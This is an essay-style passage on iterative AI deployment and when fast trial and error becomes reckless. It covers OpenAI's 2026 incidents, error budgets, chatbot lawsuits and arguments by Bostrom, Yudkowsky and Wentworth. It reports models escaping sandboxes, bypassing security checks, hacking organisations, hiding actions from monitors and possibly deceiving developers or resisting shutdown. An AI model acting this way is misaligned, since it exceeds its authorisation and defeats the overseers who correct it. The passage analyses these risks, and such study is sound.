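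OpenAI presented its caution over GPT-2 as a product of the older view. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research and a co-author of the GPT-2 report, praised most of the 2025 statement but accused OpenAI of rewriting that history. The documents from 2019 support him. OpenAI had published a weak version, studied it and used the findings to decide whether to release a stronger one, which is very close to what it later called iterative deployment. If withholding GPT-2 was an early use of that method, then the method includes holding models back, but if it was a mistake based on a bad theory, withholding the next model looks like a mistake too.

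The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, disputes the doctrine itself. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, people should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. OpenAI's answer depends on continuity, though the company called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If the risks became too great, it might restrict a model to trusted users, or release only things the model had developed, such as the design of a vaccine.

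### What tests missed in 2026

The most detailed example of the policy comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), which describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not revealed.

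Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, staff told it to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to publish them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. To do this, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. In another case, it worked around a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

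OpenAI had designed its tests for models that worked on shorter tasks. Many of its controls checked one action at a time, so each of the model's steps could look acceptable although nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

The company suspended access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which its models had been doing worse as tasks grew longer.
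- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work and can pause it and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged that the ones they missed were low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

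This completed a learning cycle, from a failure to a tested correction, before the model reached the public. But OpenAI didn't report the number of incidents or a detection rate, and it tested the safeguards only on the kinds of failure that had inspired them, so a different kind could still get through.

The limits on access didn't contain everything the model produced, either. OpenAI quickly closed the model's post on GitHub, but other people had already copied the method, and several later records on the same benchmark cite it. The method was useful to them, but a harmful result would have been just as hard to recall.

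By September OpenAI sounded less confident about the general policy. It wrote that it could not assume safety would keep pace with its models' abilities, and promised to slow or stop developing or deploying systems it could not safeguard. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that progress on safety would set his company's pace from then on, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

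### Altman on accidents, and the distance from e/acc

On 15 September 2026, at a Salesforce conference in San Francisco, Altman said that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology" (The News International, *Altman says AI accidents are coming*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to learn from accidents quickly, as aviation had, and named two American agencies as models, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board. He later explained that he wasn't equating the Hugging Face attack with a plane crash. According to the fuller version in Financial Express' *‘Trust us’*, he hoped that learning quickly from small accidents might prevent ones on the scale of a plane crash.

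This is close to Wildavsky's case for taking small risks. But even if accidents are unavoidable, there can be more or fewer of them. If every new model brings some, a company that releases models faster will probably have more. OpenAI's reports also fall short of the comparison with aviation, because OpenAI investigated its own model and decided what to publish, while the National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the airlines.

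Many effective accelerationists favour openly published models, while OpenAI's policy depends on the company being able to shut off access. Effective accelerationists also treat speed as good in itself, but OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a slower transition to very powerful AI would be easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical points.

The same conference showed that people who accept testing can still disagree widely about when safety should come first. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that companies should "run as fast as they can" and pause when a system seems out of control or unsafe, with market forces to discipline them. Financial Express' *AI safety debate takes centre stage at Dreamforce* reported that Altman said safety and monitoring had to come before new capabilities. But OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that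 a company may not know which safeguards it needs until something has gone wrong.

### Revenue and rivals

OpenAI has always been open about releasing models for revenue as well as for learning. It named revenue as a purpose of the API from the start, and in September 2020 it announced that it had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* says the 2025 doctrine "aligns well with their commercial strategy".

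Stepwise release can be profitable for AI companies and still be the right policy. Companies can also have a commercial motive to slow down, since slower progress may protect those already in front. In September 2026 the investor Michael Burry accused executives who talked of slowing down of having this motive, according to 澎湃新闻's *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (2026). OpenAI has sometimes accepted a commercial cost. ThePrint reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its Astra model for new safety checks, while its rival Anthropic had annualised revenue of over $65 billion against OpenAI's roughly $40 billion.

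Money influences which lessons a company acts on. OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, as safety research, and found that customers overwhelmingly preferred it, so the safety work also served the company's commercial interests. But OpenAI also noted that fully automated copywriting could benefit people who sell content while filling the internet with poor text. Customers are unlikely to press the company to correct that.

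A successful release also shows rivals what is possible and what people will pay for, and they may rush out their own products. If that leaves every company less time for testing, the industry could become less safe even as the first company learns more. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in 2023 when it warned about an unsafe race, but it can't measure the risk from its own users' feedback.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board, rather than the developer, decide who gets early access to a model. Outside auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would shut them out of the next release.

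### A reward that nobody wrote

The way people use a model can also change later models in ways their developers didn't choose. People publish the AI output they like and discard the rest, and developers then train new models on text from the internet. Each new model therefore learns partly from the earlier models' answers that people published.

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this selection could improve a model's planning. Qwen3 4B, a small language model, attempted three kinds of puzzle, with 1,000 tasks of each: rearranging stacked blocks, planning the work of Mars rovers, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a maze. A program discarded the failed attempts. The researchers then trained the model further on the shortest successful solution to each task, from that round or any earlier one.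 They repeated this until they had five new generations of the model.

| Puzzle | Increase in tasks solved by the fifth generation |
|---|---|
| Blocks | 196% |
| Mars rovers | 401% |
| Sokoban | 196% |

The fifth and last generation solved about three times as many block and Sokoban tasks as the original model, and five times as many rover tasks. It had learned to do more than avoid careless errors. In the blocks puzzle, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35.

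Nobody gave the model a score to maximise, but the researchers proved that the selection acted as one. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model's good attempts. A basic method called REINFORCE changes the model according to

change = average over attempts of (reward × the adjustment that makes the attempt more likely).

If the reward is 1 for an attempt that someone keeps and 0 for one that someone discards, the discarded attempts don't affect the training update, and the kept attempts become more likely. Ordinary training on the kept attempts pushes the model in the same direction, so whoever selects the attempts is setting the reward, whether or not they know it.

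That is harmless when a program checks whether a puzzle is solved, but users select for things other than correctness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a chatbot's answers are flattering, and that people publish 90% of the flattering answers and 50% of the blunt ones. About 64% of the published answers will then be flattering. If each new model reproduces the mix of answers published before it and people keep the same habits, the share rises to 76% in the next generation and 85% in the one after, even though no developer asked for flattery.

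Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a hidden reward could work against a model's safety training and a bias in the selection could build up over generations. Their experiment showed neither effect. It had no real users, and it measured progress on the same tasks that supplied the training data. Developers also filter their data and add safety training, which may outweigh the effect. Still, the result complicates the idea that a company observes its users and then decides what to correct, because some of the users' influence may reach the next model before anyone has examined it.

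### Use behind closed doors

Companies also use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, notes that outsiders know very little about it, and predicts that it will grow. A model that can do AI research is especially valuable to the company that owns it, which may keep the model internal, perhaps permanently, so that competitors don't get the same advantage.

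Internal use can teach the developer a great deal, as it did OpenAI in 2026. But it doesn't help schools, courts or governments adjust, because they can't adapt to a model they have never seen. Helping them adjust was half of the justification OpenAI gave for stepwise release in 2023. If the company eventually releases a much later version, everyone else will have to adjust at once to changes that its staff experienced gradually.

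The public also doesn't learn from internal failures unless the company reports them. OpenAI voluntarily described its long-running model's misconduct, and other developers can use the account. But OpenAI released it several weeks after restoring access, too late for outsiders to influence that decision.

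## What separates fast iteration from recklessness

Hardly anyone who wants AI to move quickly defends recklessness, and OpenAI has held models back while still racing its competitors. Long before chatbots existed, management researchers and software engineers were working out when fast trial and error becomes careless. Their criteria set conditions on how an organisation fails but let it experiment as often as it likes within those conditions, which suits people who favour speed.

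### Intelligent failure

In *Learning through Failure* (1992), the management scholar Sim Sitkin argued that organisations need regular small losses. Success encourages people to carry on as they are, and a disaster makes them defensive, but a small loss gets their attention without frightening them. Sitkin called a failure intelligent if it came from a carefully planned action with an uncertain outcome and was modest in scale. People also had to act and respond quickly, in a field familiar enough for them to work out what had gone wrong.

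Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School developed the idea of intelligent failure in *Right Kind of Wrong* (2023). In her version, a failure is intelligent if it happens on new ground, in pursuit of a goal, and with good reason to expect that the attempt might work. It must also be as small as it can be while still being informative, and someone must learn from it. A chemist who tries an unknown reaction in a test tube and records the result meets these conditions even if the tube cracks. He would break the condition on size by trying it first in a factory tank, and the condition on new ground by repeating a colleague's failed experiment because he never looked it up.

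OpenAI's early limit on the length of GPT-3's output passes this test fairly well, since the company had a reason for it and relaxed it for a few customers first. Its light filtering of GPT-3's training data does worse, because the problem was foreseeable.

The newest models are harder to judge. Edmondson asks that failures occur in unfamiliar areas, but Sitkin also wanted people to know the area well enough to learn from them. A developer may see that a model has disobeyed an instruction without knowing which part of its training caused it. Developers also need some idea of how large a failure could become to keep it as small as possible.

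### Staged rollout and the error budget

Software engineers have a routine for keeping failures small. They give a new version to perhaps 1% of users and compare its error rate with that of the old version. If the new version does well, they extend it to 10%, then half, then everyone. If errors rise above a limit the engineers chose beforehand, a program returns users to the old version without waiting for anyone to decide.

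Google added a rule for how much failure to accept in total. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by the company's engineers, Benjamin Treynor Sloss writes that "100% is the wrong reliability target for basically everything". Users can't tell a perfect service from a nearly perfect one, because their own phones and internet connections fail more often than either. A team therefore sets a target below 100% and treats the remainder as an error budget, which it may spend on the failures that new releases cause. For a monthly target of 99.9%,

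error budget = (1 − 0.999) × 30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 43.2 minutes.

The team can release as often as it likes while some of the 43.2 minutes remain. Once they are used up, it releases only urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. This settles an old dispute between the developers, who want to ship new features, and the people who have to keep the service running. They don't have to argue about whether a release is too risky, because monitoring software counts the failures.

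Careful releases also use less of the budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one release in ten is bad and that the team takes 20 minutes to notice and reverse it. If each failure uses an amount of budget equal to its length in minutes multiplied by the share of users it affects, the total used depends heavily on how the team rolls out its releases.

| How the team releases | Cost of one bad release | Bad releases the monthly budget covers | Releases per month before the budget runs out |
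|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone at once | 20 minutes | 2 | about 20 |
| To 1% of users first | 0.2 minutes | 216 | about 2,160 |

With a staged rollout, the budget would allow about 2,000 releases a month, more than any team would make, so it hardly limits the team. A team's speed depends on the measured harm from its failures, so it can move faster if it makes them smaller and has to slow down if it keeps causing outages.

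AI companies can copy the rollout more easily than the budget. An outage is obvious within minutes, but a program can reverse a bad release only if it measures the right thing. OpenAI tried a flattering GPT-4o update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, but had to withdraw the update after releasing it in 2025. Small trials can also miss rare harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous encouragement in one conversation in a million, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of including a case. At 100 million conversations a day, there would be about 100 cases daily.

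The error budget also relies on a service being able to recover. Google's engineers usually count failures over a moving window, so a failure drops out of the calculation after a few weeks and releases can start again. A death, however, is permanent, and Treynor Sloss made exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. An AI company could still stop releases when serious incidents per million conversations exceeded a set limit, but it would have to decide how many people it would allow to be hurt.

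### Who bears the failure

Minutes of downtime also don't measure who is harmed. When SpaceX loses an uncrewed test rocket, the company that chose the test bears most of the loss. Patients in a drug trial risk their health, but doctors must tell them what the trial is testing and let them leave. A company that finds out what its chatbot does by releasing it to the public may be experimenting on people who don't know they are in a trial. A fast method that is sensible when a company risks its own property can therefore be reckless when it risks other people's lives.

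A lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates this objection. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 for negligence and wrongful death. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his family about them.

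In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Matthew Raine said he and his wife had thought ChatGPT was a study tool. He also quoted a talk Altman gave on the day Raine's son Adam died, recommending that AI systems be released to get feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Raine asked, "low stakes for who?" His question is difficult for anyone who defends stepwise release, because the stakes may be low for society as a whole, which can learn from a death and carry on, but they were as high as possible for Adam.

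OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the company argued that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His father testified that the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Both counts could be accurate, and neither shows whether the chatbot contributed to his death. OpenAI also pointed to its terms of service, which bar users under 18 and say that people use ChatGPT "at your sole risk". That clause assigns responsibility for failures to the user, whether or not a court upholds it.

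Some of the people harmed never accepted any terms. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Lawsuits on behalf of both estates allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the suit for Soelberg's estate go ahead alongside the one for his mother's. The judge wrote that whether the chatbot's design led to self-harm and whether it led to harm to a third party were not necessarily the same question.

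The Raines' case has not reached a verdict. A court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists it among the suits that one San Francisco court is handling together. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the coordination began in February 2026 with twelve cases, and that courts still have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Product liability law doesn't normally cover services, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service".

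Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits the same day and expected them to join the San Francisco proceeding. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If that count succeeds, a company could be liable for its experiments as well as its products.

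In a related case, the complaint accuses OpenAI of a strategy of releasing powerful products and "learning from what happens", according to the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group involved in the litigation. A defender of the strategy could reply that no laboratory test would have reproduced months of private conversation with a troubled teenager. But the Raines also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged Adam's messages for self-harm and that nobody acted. If so, the company had the information and still did not meet Edmondson's last condition.

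Having to pay compensation could give the company a financial reason to prevent another death. But courts are slow compared with AI development, and any judgment in these lawsuits will concern a model that OpenAI has already retired. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to The Hans India's *Parents sue OpenAI, allege ChatGPT urged daughter to stop epilepsy medication*, ten days after coordination of the lawsuits began. The suits may have sped up that decision, although OpenAI had already introduced a successor, GPT-5.

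### Speeding up defence first

All these criteria concern how a company develops a technology, but Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more interested in which technologies people develop. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to Andreessen's manifesto, he agreed that technology does enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he denied that the profit motive would reliably lead people to build the right things. In his alternative, d/acc, "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He argued that people should put extra effort into technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack.

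Buterin's examples include cleaner indoor air, which would slow many epidemics without anyone having to identify the virus first, and software that a computer has proved free of certain faults. Neither requires trusting a government or company to decide who is dangerous. The proposal also addresses harm that an error budget doesn't measure, since a program that helps people design a pathogen could run for a year without an outage and use none of its budget.

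Defensive security work is hard to tell from an attack because both rely on the same skill in finding flaws. In autumn 2026 OpenAI used teams of AI agents to test its own security, and they found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the root cause had been fixed in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but no new version had come out. Because the delay was in distributing the fix, finding flaws faster would help defenders only if patches also reached users faster.

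In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin proposed supplementing defence with stronger legal liability for AI. If that proved too weak, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep working. No company could ignore this requirement, but it would take a degree of international agreement that does not exist.

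### Running until something looks unsafe

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave a much simpler rule at the Salesforce conference in September 2026: run fast, and pause if a product proves unsafe. 澎湃新闻 reports that he also saw no need for new laws and no conflict between innovation and safety. Manufacturers have made a version of this rule work. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to stop production, and the company still makes cars very quickly.

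The worker on the line can see the fault, though, and has little to lose by pulling the cord. Huang's rule doesn't set a level of harm at which a company must stop, or require anyone outside the company to measure it. The decision to stop therefore depends largely on how the people in charge interpret a warning. Five days earlier, Huang had suggested that AI companies were raising fears about cybersecurity to create demand for their products, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). An executive who believes that will need a lot of evidence before stopping.

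Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a laboratory that neglects safety will fall behind because people won't use agents that ignore their wishes. This is a reason to trust companies to avoid harming their customers, but a weaker reason to trust them to avoid harming outsiders. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and customers' displeasure doesn't protect an organisation that never chose to use the agents.

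### Whether the stopping rules bind

Anthropic once had a more definite rule than Huang's. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's abilities. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

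A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, which makes nobody safer. But only one company can be well ahead at a time. If every company adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would pause, and in a close race none would. A similar condition on Google's error budgets would let a team that had used up its budget keep releasing whenever a rival's product was gaining on it.

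Even so, AI companies stopped work several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe that summer's interruptions, and Reuters reported in September on a release that OpenAI shelved.

| Company | What it stopped | What led to it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and early signs that Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity | Two weeks; the largest planned training run waited until 28 August |
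| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Claude models' break-ins at three organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models, and other work in which they used tools | A research model's use of a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days |
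| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do | No release by the end of September |

The Associated Press connected OpenAI's September pause to a different cause, its agents' probing of US government websites over the summer.

These interruptions are evidence that a company in a race will sometimes stop. OpenAI said its stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. The interruptions do not show that Anthropic's old pledge was unnecessary, because Anthropic suspended particular tests and training environments, while the pledge had covered development itself.

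Most of the interruptions also began after something had gone wrong, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. OpenAI's August pause came closest to following a rule set in advance. Before Astra existed, OpenAI had defined a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. Early evidence that the model might reach that level helped prompt the pause. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, with its most dangerous abilities restricted.

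OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for smaller decisions. Software now monitors its stronger models' tool use in training and tests. If the software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. This rule is the nearest thing in AI to an automatic return to the old version, because work pauses when staff are unsure. Max More would put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to interrupt the work, and OpenAI's rule does the opposite.

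The rule works only as well as the monitoring it depends on. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, announced on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Google also does its own monitoring, but millions of users notice when its services fail, whereas few people outside OpenAI would notice if an agent in a closed research system went unmonitored.

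OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws they had used. It said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. This finding is useful evidence, but it doesn't show whether a more capable agent could find a harder route. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had released a later model, Astra 6.2, by late November.

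## The objection that some errors cannot be learned from

OpenAI was able to repair its research systems and resume training in October 2026 because the damage its agents had done was reversible. Critics of fast trial and error accept that people learn from failures like that. They object that advanced AI could also cause failures that leave nobody to learn from them, and failures that do harm nobody can repair.

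### Disasters without survivors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the objection its standard form in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A fatal car crash is personal and final, while a world war can affect everyone, but humanity recovers. An existential risk is both global and final. With such risks, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before they had seen an example.

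Bostrom thought that societies would be bad at handling errors they cannot learn from, because their habits and institutions come from long experience of epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, after which the survivors could change the rules. He also expected markets to provide too little protection, because whoever pays for it also protects people who don't pay.

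Bostrom considers the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, to be the first existential risk that people created. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might start a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. This was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to decide using the knowledge they have at the time. The physicists could not safely test the possibility by experiment, so they did calculations, which shows that people can learn about a danger without running into it. But they understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate what would happen, and nobody can yet calculate what a large AI model will do.

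Bostrom acknowledges that people can learn about some existential risks from smaller versions of them. Scientists, for example, use small meteorites to estimate the danger from large ones. Much of the argument about AI is over whether today's failures are small versions of a catastrophe or have little in common with one.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people must align AI correctly on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but he thinks those have too little in common with the dangerous system. If that system kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. He thinks researchers with unlimited retries would find out within a century which ideas worked.

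Yudkowsky would accept a powerful and useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He objects to building one now because he thinks present methods would almost certainly fail. This is a much stronger claim than that there is only one try, since a first try can succeed, as the Apollo 11 Moon landing did.

He expects failure because of how developers train AI. They let a system act, judge the results and adjust it. They can't do this with actions that would kill the people judging them, so they have to train the system in safe conditions and hope its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Some faults may not show up in safe conditions. A system might behave well because it knows people are watching and it is too weak to defy them.

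Researchers could try to provoke such faults early, in weak systems. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help, but only if they guessed the right faults, produced them, and found fixes that still worked on a much stronger system. He also thinks they would face a deadline, because he estimates that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period when AI cannot kill everyone, and "After" is when it could if it preferred to. They imagine testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a good dictator by letting him pretend to be dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so the test shows little about what he would do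 with an army. Researchers might try to convince a weak AI that it had real power, but they are worried about AIs that they could not fool in this way.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists who have just discovered Newton's mechanics would want to accept, since the theory has made a vast number of correct predictions with only a few small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They would fail, because Newton's theory breaks down near the speed of light. The story is a fair warning that a theory can pass every available test and still fail outside the range tested. But it doesn't show how often that happens, and the same mechanics, worked out from planets and falling bodies, took astronauts to the Moon.

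In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky adds that an error can destroy the means of correcting errors. NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent an update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so NASA could never send another. An AI company that relies on retraining or shutting down a faulty model could similarly lose either option if the model learns to prevent it.

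Yudkowsky's other examples include the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War and Germany went around in 1940. France had learned a great deal from the first war but got no second chance to apply what it learned from the next. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that Germany's plan was also a single gamble, and it worked, so having one try makes failure permanent but doesn't make it likely. Another reader thought the real disagreement was over how much of what people learn from earlier systems would carry over, which no historical analogy can measure.

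### How trial and error can fail quietly

Trial and error can also fail long before any critical try. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that people are good at fixing faults they can see, so if AI kills everyone, it will probably be because something stopped people from seeing its faults or correcting them in time. He mentions two familiar possibilities, a sudden jump in ability and an AI that deliberately deceives its developers, but spends most of the essay on less dramatic ones.

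One obstacle to learning from errors is that people train a system to hide its problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, and the customers are no better off. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly, has the same effect. It removes some real faults, but it also rewards answers whose faults the raters overlook, so the remaining faults are harder to find.

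Wentworth admits that companies give their staff reasons to hide problems all the time and that humanity has survived, but he replies that wiping out the species was hard with twentieth-century technology. His criticism of RLHF is strongest where the raters are the only check. With GPT-4o's flattery, people other than the raters noticed the fault.

People may also fail to ask the right question. Suppose someone gets an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. It works perfectly, and he publishes the plans. He never asked whether it could be turned into a bomb, so the AI never mentioned that it could. More tests of the generator wouldn't have revealed the danger, because they would have measured only how well it produced power.

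Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, but its damage to people's brains became clear only after decades of wide use. Governments eventually banned it, so in one sense trial and error worked, but the ban came too late for the people already harmed. Introducing a hundred new petrol blends a year would not have revealed the damage sooner, because the delay came from the effect of lead on the body.

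Finally, trial and error improves only what people measure. Wentworth borrows an example from another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano. A campaign can test a thousand messages to find out which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can count votes. It can't use the same method to learn how to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote. Christiano worries that AI will make people far better at reaching measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes, while the problems they actually wanted to solve, such as crime itself, get worse without anyone noticing.

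Wentworth infers that researchers should mostly work on the cases where iteration fails, since people would probably survive the others anyway. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) answers that those cases are not fixed in advance, because what people do now affects whether they can iterate later. Reasoning without observation isn't a safe alternative, because small mistakes build up in a long chain of argument until the conclusion can hardly be trusted.

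The AI researcher Max Harms tried to put numbers on the dispute. Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, imagines a very careful project to improve an AI called Yunna, which is about as capable as a thousand brilliant people working together. Its developers have trained it, imperfectly, to accept correction and shutdown. They can read its reasoning, and they set traps to catch it misbehaving. He guesses that a jump in ability has a 25% chance of ruining the project, deception 50%, and confusion about what the developers really want 70%. The chance of avoiding all three is then

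0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%.

Harms considers the project reckless and disputes only the claim that it must fail. He multiplies guessed probabilities of avoiding each of the three dangers, which assumes that the dangers are independent. If a team that avoids one tends to avoid the others, the chance of success could be as high as 30%, and if avoiding one makes another more likely, it could be below 11%.

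In the comments, Wentworth replied that training can reward an AI for sounding as if it has searched its own mind for bad intentions, but cannot reward it for actually searching. Harms compared this to teaching algebra, where a pupil might cheat on one test, but a teacher who sets harder problems and watches closely will eventually have good reason to think the pupil understands.

### The arithmetic of ruin

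Repeated small risks can add up to a large one. If each trial has the same chance *p* of ending in a disaster that nobody can recover from, then

chance of disaster within *n* trials = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each trial carries a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 trials is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If people keep running such trials, disaster eventually becomes almost certain, however much they gain along the way.

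Accelerationists can object that the chance will fall as people learn. If each trial halves the chance for the next one, the risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total stays below 2%. But each new AI system is usually more capable than the last, which could raise the chance. The table shows how much these changes affect the total risk.

| Chance of disaster, starting at 1% | Total after 10 trials | Total after 50 trials |
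|---|---|---|
| Grows by a twentieth after each trial | 12% | 88% |
| Stays the same | 10% | 39% |
| Shrinks by a twentieth after each trial | 8% | 17% |
| Halves after each trial | 2% | 2% |

After ten trials, the first three rows still look much alike. People who had survived that far would struggle to tell from their record whether they were heading for 88% or 17%.

Slowing down reduces the total risk only if people use the extra time to make each trial safer or to decide that they should stop. If the chance of disaster stays at 1% per trial, the total over 50 trials is 39%, whether they run monthly for just over four years or yearly for half a century. The slower schedule only postpones the disaster.

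Yudkowsky thinks nearly all the danger lies in one trial, so his argument needs a different calculation. Suppose ten harmless trials come before an eleventh that would have a 20% chance of disaster if nobody learned anything from the first ten. If each harmless trial removes a tenth of the remaining danger, the chance falls to about 7%. If each removes only a hundredth, it is still about 18%. Running the ten trials faster changes neither figure unless haste affects how much people learn from them. The dispute is therefore over whether early trials reduce the danger of the later one, and whether they reduce it enough before someone runs that trial.

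### Learning in a world with traps

Computer scientists have studied a more general version of the problem in reinforcement learning theory, where a trap is a set of situations that an agent (the learner) can enter but never leave. Many guarantees that an agent will learn to act well assume there are no traps, so the agent can always recover from a mistake and try something else.

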